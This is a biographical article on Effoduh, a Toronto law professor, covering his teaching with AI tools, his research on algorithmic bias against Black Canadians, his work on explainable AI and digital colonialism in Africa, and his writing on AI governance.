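Effoduh joined the Lincoln Alexander School of Law on 1 January 2024, while he was still working on his doctorate. He had announced the job on X three days earlier and called it "my ultimate dream come true", TheCable reported.

The school is named after Canada's first Black member of parliament. It opened in 2020 with technology as one of its areas of focus, according to Grady (2024) in *TMU professors explore AI’s evolving role in education*. Effoduh told Silverberg that he had heard about its focus on "social justice through a technology lens" and knew it was for him.

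### Teaching

He teaches technology law, data science law and cybersecurity law, according to the World Economic Forum. The data science course is also called Critical Approaches to Data, Algorithms, and Science in the Law. Students try generative AI tools such as ChatGPT for legal research, analysis and case preparation, and examine how these tools affect privacy, workers and the environment.

According to Silverberg, Effoduh was one of the few professors at the school who encouraged students when they took up ChatGPT. He expects them to learn how the technology works and to use it ethically. He told Grady that they could treat it as a "thinking partner" when looking for ideas, but warned that its outputs "are not representative of high-quality legal reasoning". He also thought, in November 2024, that students who explored what the tools could do would see that the tools would not replace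 them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so exploring them may reassure students less now.

Effoduh also uses AI in his teaching. Software transcribes and summarises his three-hour lectures, which helps students who struggle with long recordings. It also shows him how much of the time he spends talking.

In a winter course called Tech Law and Society, he asks students to propose uses of AI that would improve access to justice in Canada. They have suggested tools that put legal information into simpler language and platforms where young people can learn about justice. Both ideas resemble Law2Go, his digital library of human-rights law.

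One project involved the Toronto Transit Commission (TTC), which runs the city's buses and subway. It probably took place in 2024, since Silverberg's undated article seems to be from autumn 2025 and places it a year earlier. Effoduh first asked his students how AI could help prevent fare evasion. One student instead proposed combining anonymised travel records with census data to find gaps in service for low-income riders. The class presented its ideas at a "Demo Day" to which staff from the TTC, the fare-card system Presto and the regional transit agency Metrolinx were invited.

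Silverberg does not report whether the TTC used the proposal. The proposal raises the kind of privacy question the course covers, because an unusual pattern of journeys can identify a person even when the records contain no names.

Effoduh also planned a field trip to an Ontario community where, according to Silverberg, data centres had used so much cooling water that water levels had fallen. He was among the first recipients of the university's Black-Focused Pedagogy Grant, for his teaching on critical race theory and Afrofuturism in AI and law. Critical race theory studies how law and institutions sustain racial inequality, and Afrofuturism imagines technology and the future through Black history and culture.

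### Algorithmic bias against Black Canadians

Race is also central to his Canadian research. In a project called "Codes for Algorithmic Justice", he is evaluating how regulation could address algorithmic bias against Black Canadians. The project has an Explore grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, but Toronto Metropolitan University gives no amount or dates. Universities usually award these grants themselves, using federal funds, for small or early-stage projects.

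On 23 July 2025, Effoduh brought 70 experts to the university for a consultation called "Black Futures by Design". The Law Commission of Canada, a federal body that advises on law reform, supported it. In *Black Futures by Design*, Effoduh (2026) described it as the first national, community-centred forum in Canada on AI regulation and racial justice. The four subjects discussed were finance and work, health, knowledge and culture, and government and justice.

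Participants were particularly concerned that software can discriminate without using any data on race, because a lender's system may rely on postal codes, surnames or immigration history, which can all stand in for race. They also thought that banks designed their systems around large loans, while many Black-owned businesses need only a few thousand dollars. Such a system could overlook a sound business because the loan it needed was too small.

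Participants cited two Somali women, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, who faced losing their refugee status after facial recognition falsely matched them with two people who had entered Canada as Kenyan citizens. Participants counted more than six Federal Court cases about false matches, all involving Black people.

Other evidence was weaker. One participant said that facial recognition had an error rate of 34 per cent for Black women and 0.8 per cent for white men. Those numbers match a 2018 test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, but that test covered software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, not software that matched two faces. Effoduh also described a Toronto hospital's trial of an algorithm that ranked Black patients as lower risk because they had received less pain treatment in the past. He did not name the hospital. Twice he credited the same remark to two different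 speakers, so the quotations need checking too.

He made five recommendations, mostly addressed to the federal government.

| Recommendation | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Test government systems for racial bias | Independent reviewers would compare results by race before a high-impact system came into use, and departments would publish the findings |
| Create a Black AI Governance and Innovation Council | The council would review AI bills and commission research, and the minister would have to answer its public recommendations in writing |
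| Set up an investment fund | Black-led companies and researchers would get cheap or free computing power and grants |
| Ban some high-risk uses | The ban would cover real-time facial recognition in public, predictive policing based on biased crime data, and risk scoring in child welfare and immigration |
| Draw on Afrofuturism | Black ideas and languages would help shape what AI is for |

The first recommendation is the easiest to put into practice, because federal departments already have to assess the impact of automated decision systems. If racial disparity in a system's decisions reached a set level, the system would be suspended automatically until the department fixed it. But the federal rules do not cover banks, private employers or hospitals, where participants saw many of the harms.

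It would also require data on race, and the participants disagreed about whether health services should collect it. Some argued that discrimination would stay invisible without the data, while others feared misuse and stigma. Effoduh reported this disagreement, but his recommendation depends on settling it, at least for federal systems.

The proposed bans would reach further, but they need legislation, and Canada's previous attempt at an AI law had stalled. The fifth recommendation is more an outlook than a measure a government could adopt.

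In September 2025, two months after the consultation, the federal government announced a task force on its national AI strategy. Effoduh signed an open letter about the task force's lack of Black Canadians with relevant expertise, and discussed the issue on Verdicts & Voices, the Canadian Bar Association's podcast. According to National Magazine's *A clear act of tokenism*, on the day the letter went out the government added a 28th member, who was Black but still a law student. Effoduh told the magazine that algorithmic racism is not always a technical error and can come from "broader structures of power".

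The government's strategy promises "AI for All". In *Without Black Voices, Canada’s AI Strategy Is Already Broken*, maxpolicy questioned who "all" includes when the task force lacked Black representation.

### Explaining AI to the people who use it

In his writing on Africa, Effoduh raises a similar problem, that people depend on AI systems that others designed without them in mind. One response is explainable AI, the effort to show people why a system produced a particular result. In *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Effoduh (2024) argued that the main international guidelines on explainability often rest on Western assumptions. "Global South" in the title loosely means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

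He based the essay on his doctoral fieldwork and gave figures that his profiles lack: 255 interviews and twenty months in the field, over several trips from December 2020 to November 2023. He had told Osgoode that he finished in April, so he may have gone back for more interviews. Besides experts, officials and developers, he met currency dealers in Abuja, dairy farmers in Kenya and gold miners in South Africa.

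Many of these people found AI useful but could not learn how it worked. The currency dealers' app had pictures of more than 40 currencies but labelled Nigeria's as "other". Herders in Kenya used an app that diagnosed cattle from photographs. It often classed their lean local breeds as undernourished, because its standard for a healthy weight was close to that of larger Western breeds such as the Holstein. The herders suspected that the app did not suit their animals, but had no way to check or to tell the developers.

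Effoduh proposed human "AI explainers", modelled on midwives and on griots, the West African storytellers and musicians who preserve and interpret a community's history. He had seen staff do similar work at a women's health organisation in Tanzania that used AI to read ultrasound videos. Some women worried when the software flagged a problem without giving a reason, or changed its assessment between scans. The developers trained the staff, mainly midwives and public-health specialists, who then explained the results in Swahili, warned of possible errors and told women when they needed further care.

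This seems a practical way to help patients, but if the software gives no reason for a result, a midwife cannot know the real reason and can only say what such a measurement usually means. Effoduh reported that the explainers increased trust, but he did not report whether they led to better medical decisions, and more trust in a faulty system could do harm. An explanation would not have corrected the cattle app's template either. Effoduh accepted that explainability would not fix such faults, but thought it would help people notice them.

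Developers may see less need for explanations than Effoduh does. In a separate study, *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) looked at practitioners who work on AI for social good in the Global South. Many did not use explainability techniques, partly because they thought the techniques were less valuable for people with little digital knowledge. But some of the Kenyan farmers told Effoduh they were keen to know how the "magical" software worked, which suggests that developers can underestimate their users.

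### TWAIL and digital colonialism

Much of Effoduh's recent work uses TWAIL (Third World Approaches to International Law), whose scholars argue that even rules that seem neutral can preserve the advantages European powers gained from their colonies. In *Rethinking How International Law is Taught in Universities*, Ezirigwe (2025) noted that TWAIL prescribes no specific method. This gives scholars freedom but can make the school hard to define.

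Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) applied the approach to AI in *TWAILing AI Governance*, arguing that technology companies take data from Africans much as colonial powers took raw materials, and give little in return. Contractors in Kenya pay people poorly to review disturbing content for AI training. Powerful states write the main rules on AI, and African governments have to adapt to them. In their view, growing technology centres such as Lagos and Nairobi do not end this dependence, because these centres still work within standards and markets that others shape.

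The two authors proposed three responses. They wanted international law to recognise data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and the wealth that comes from it. They also wanted African countries to develop AI together, and lawyers to stop treating technology as neutral.

Some of their legal claims are less convincing than their account of unequal power. They wrote that investment treaties, which protect foreign companies, prevent countries from passing laws that could hurt those companies' profits, such as data-protection laws. But they cited a Nigerian regulation that requires companies to keep certain data in the country, and most African countries now have data-protection rules. The treaties may make such laws riskier to enforce, but they have not stopped governments from passing them.

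Effoduh's article "Digital Colonialism and the Role of Local Intermediaries" appeared in the Business and Human Rights Journal in October 2025, according to Toronto Metropolitan University. It attributes a larger role in digital colonialism to Africans, arguing that African governments, technology elites and influencers help foreign companies profit from African data. They do so partly by leaving gaps in policy and partly through their cultural attachment to Western platforms. This argument also helps explain why a government might fail to protect its citizens even when no treaty prevents it from doing so. The article calls for stronger regional regulation, investment in African technology and better digital education.

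But if governments are among the intermediaries, giving them more control over data may not protect their citizens. Jani (2026) raised a related doubt in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, though not in reply to Effoduh. Drawing on research in Kenya, Jani argued that digital sovereignty does not always increase autonomy and can deepen dependence.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

Effoduh also co-wrote *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* with seven others. The 2025 report, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, discusses how countries could share the gains from AI. It lists three primary authors, and he is not one of them, so it is unclear how much of the argument is his.

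The report gives three reasons for sharing. Some people want poorer countries to develop faster, others want those countries to build and control their own technology, and leading AI states may want allies and influence. Effoduh favours the second aim in his work in Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL).

Clare, Manning and Dennis explained in a summary that the best method depends on the aim. Sharing computing power and expertise could help countries build their own systems, but could also spread dangerous technology. Cheaper access to existing systems may be easier to arrange, but recipients could come to depend on the states that supply them. Money would give recipients the most freedom, but would be hard to organise and might not give them a say in how AI develops.

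The paper also considered whether such schemes were needed. Prices were falling and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models, so markets might spread many of the benefits without them. Companies and governments might also refuse to give up valuable resources.

Others have since written about the subject. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stressed in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* how much the rivalry between the United States and China affects who benefits from AI. That December, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that the way AI is being developed could exclude billions of people. Those colleagues included Chinasa Okolo, one of Effoduh's co-authors on the earlier report.

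### Football and other recent writing

In 2026 Effoduh wrote an essay for the World Economic Forum, "What a chip in a football teaches us about governing AI". The ball at that year's World Cup contained a motion sensor that took 500 readings a second and sent data to the video referees, according to Al Majalla's *2026 World Cup*. Effoduh argued that the refereeing showed how AI can perfect detection without fixing the rules and power structures around it. For example, a sensor can help establish when a player touched the ball, but it can't determine whether the offside rule is fair.

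Another legal commentary on the tournament, Opinio Juris' *Algorithmic Refereeing at the 2026 World Cup* (2026), pointed out that the laws of football give the referee "full authority", but that it is unclear whose authority counts when a decision comes through an algorithm nobody can inspect. This is close to Effoduh's view, on his university profile, that justice in the digital age begins with "the right to contest the machine".

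He has also written about AI-generated false information and the work of law clerks, a possible universal convention on AI, and the decolonisation of AI governance in Africa. Some publication dates conflict. The university lists his article on Africa's energy poverty under 2024 on one page and March 2026 on another.

### Current posts

Effoduh is editor-in-chief of the Transnational Tech Law Review and an editor of the Transnational Human Rights Review. He also coordinates "Canada's Rights Role in Sub-Saharan Africa", a research partnership between Canada and several African countries. He was a 2025/26 fellow of the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, the university's cybersecurity centre. The World Economic Forum still listed the fellowship in August 2026.

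As a UNESCO expert on AI and the rule of law, he trains judges, law teachers and legal officers to use AI in their work. Toronto Metropolitan University does not say when he began or which countries he has taught in.

Sources disagree about whether he has left the World Economic Forum's council on frontier risks. TheCable listed membership among his former roles when he got the Toronto job, but the Forum still described him as a member in August 2026.

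He may have taken on another post since. Carolino reported Effoduh's doctorate in an article about the first access to justice research fellow of the Law Commission and Osgoode, so Effoduh is very probably that fellow.
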